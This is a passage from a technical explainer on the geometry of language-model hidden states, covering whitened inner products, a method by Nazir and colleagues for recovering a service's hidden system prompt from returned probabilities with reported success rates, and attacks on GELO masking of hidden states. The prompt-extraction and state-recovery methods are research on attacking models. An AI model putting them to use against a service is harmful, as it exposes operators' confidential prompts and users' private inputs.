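An outsider can calculate this without knowing G. The token differences become Gᵀu and Gᵀv, and the covariance matrix becomes GᵀΣG, so G cancels.

For hidden states, the matching inner product is hᵀΣh′. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives a formula that helps explain what it measures. Under this inner product, the distance between two states equals the root mean square difference between their centred logits. The cosine between two states is therefore the correlation between their logits across the vocabulary. For the states (2, 1) and (1, −2) in the three-token model, this cosine is about 0.33 in any coordinates.

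This cosine is well defined because it is a property of the outputs. It gives every token equal weight, however rare, and it doesn't determine the angle between the two states inside the model.

Whitening also creates some of the geometry that researchers observe. In the three-token model, it turns the rows into the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the first two rows' differences from the third are always 60 degrees apart. This would happen with any three rows that form a triangle, even random ones. In general, whitening makes d + 1 tokens in d dimensions equally far apart if their differences span the space.

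Yao and colleagues describe a related objection from Golechha and colleagues. Whitening can make directions nearly perpendicular, and directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. At width 4,096, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. A right angle between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as independent, unless unrelated or random directions give a clearly different result.

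*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this inner product to study how concepts from different languages affect one another, and treats values near zero as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. The objection applies most directly to these near-zero values, since large values are harder to explain as an effect of high dimension.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Knowing the states up to an invertible matrix is enough for some purposes. For example, Nazir and colleagues recover a service's hidden prompt, such as a system message, from the probabilities the model returns while it writes a reply.

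The method uses the log-ratios described earlier to recover one state for each step of the reply. It passes the sequence of states through a small adapter network to T5, an open language model. Nazir and colleagues trained T5 to write out the hidden prompt, using replies to two million known prompts.

Since the unknown matrix is the same for every prompt, the first layer of the adapter can learn to undo it or work around it. The method never compares a recovered state with the original, and it doesn't require knowing any angles.

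An earlier method used the full list of probabilities, but only for the first token of the reply. When Nazir and colleagues also limited their method to the first token, it exactly recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the earlier method. On the base model, both methods recovered 27%. The compressed states thus worked at least as well as the full lists.

The larger gains came from using more steps of the reply. With 64 steps, the method recovered 51% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On requests for code, which were unlike its training data, it recovered 60%, compared with 17%. It did less well on a set of conversations about helpful and harmful requests, where it recovered 13%. It also did less well on Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 33% of the ordinary prompts with 32 steps. For the base version of Llama 2, the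 best way of asking the model to repeat its prompt recovered more code requests and conversations than this method.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different last hidden states. This result concerns whether a state determines its prompt and doesn't address whether outputs determine the state's coordinates.

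### Hiding states from an untrusted processor

The difference between invertible and orthogonal matrices also matters for keeping hidden states secret. In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, Belikov and Fedotov (2026) consider a company that runs an open model partly on secure hardware and partly on faster processors whose memory an attacker can read. The secure hardware masks the hidden states before sending them to the faster processors for large matrix multiplications.

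Suppose a batch contains n tokens, and let the rows of H be their hidden states. The secure hardware picks a secret n × n matrix A and sends AH to the fast processor, which multiplies it by a public weight matrix M. The secure hardware then multiplies the result by A⁻¹ to get HM. It picks a new A for every batch, so an attacker can't combine batches to work out A.

A multiplies H from the left, so it mixes different tokens and leaves the coordinates in place. The unknown matrix in the earlier sections mixes the coordinates of each state instead. An orthogonal matrix that mixes coordinates preserves the dot products between tokens, which are the entries of HHᵀ. An orthogonal mask that mixes tokens preserves the relations between coordinates:

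(AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH.

HᵀH measures how the coordinates vary together across the batch. If the states have mean zero, it is their covariance matrix up to a constant factor. For two tokens with states (2, 1) and (3, −1), HᵀH has rows (13, −1) and (−1, 2). Masking the states with the earlier rotation gives (−1.2, 1.4) and (3.4, 0.2), which have the same HᵀH. Masking them with G gives (7, 1) and (3, −1), from which the attacker calculates a different matrix, with rows (58, 4) and (4, 2).

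The leak helps an attacker because hidden states vary mainly in a few directions. In the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, Belikov and Fedotov estimate that the states effectively use about 123 of their 4,096 dimensions. An attacker can identify those directions from the covariance and search a much smaller space.

A general invertible mask hides the covariance, but the secure hardware must calculate an inverse for every batch, and a mask that stretches some directions much more than others magnifies rounding errors. Belikov and Fedotov therefore also tested orthogonal masks with extra random rows, called shields, added to H. The attacker then sees only the sum of the covariance matrices of H and the shields.

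When shields made up 5% of the rows and were about as long as ordinary states, independent component analysis recovered some states almost perfectly. In batches of 256 or more tokens, the top 5% had cosines of about 0.97 or higher with the true states. With shields ten times as long, the threshold for the top 5% fell below 0.28. Against Gaussian shields of that length, a neural network trained to detect which texts were in a batch still gave the correct texts about half of the total probability, compared with 6% by chance.

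Even a general invertible mask can't hide the subspace that the tokens' states span, because the masked rows span the same subspace. If a batch has fewer rows than the model has dimensions, an attacker could guess the start of a prompt, compute its state from the public weights and check whether it lies in that subspace. Shields add directions to the subspace but don't remove any. Rounding would make the check less reliable. So would the concentration of the states in a few directions, because wrong guesses would also lie close to the subspace. Belikov and Fedotov don't claim a cryptographic proof of security.
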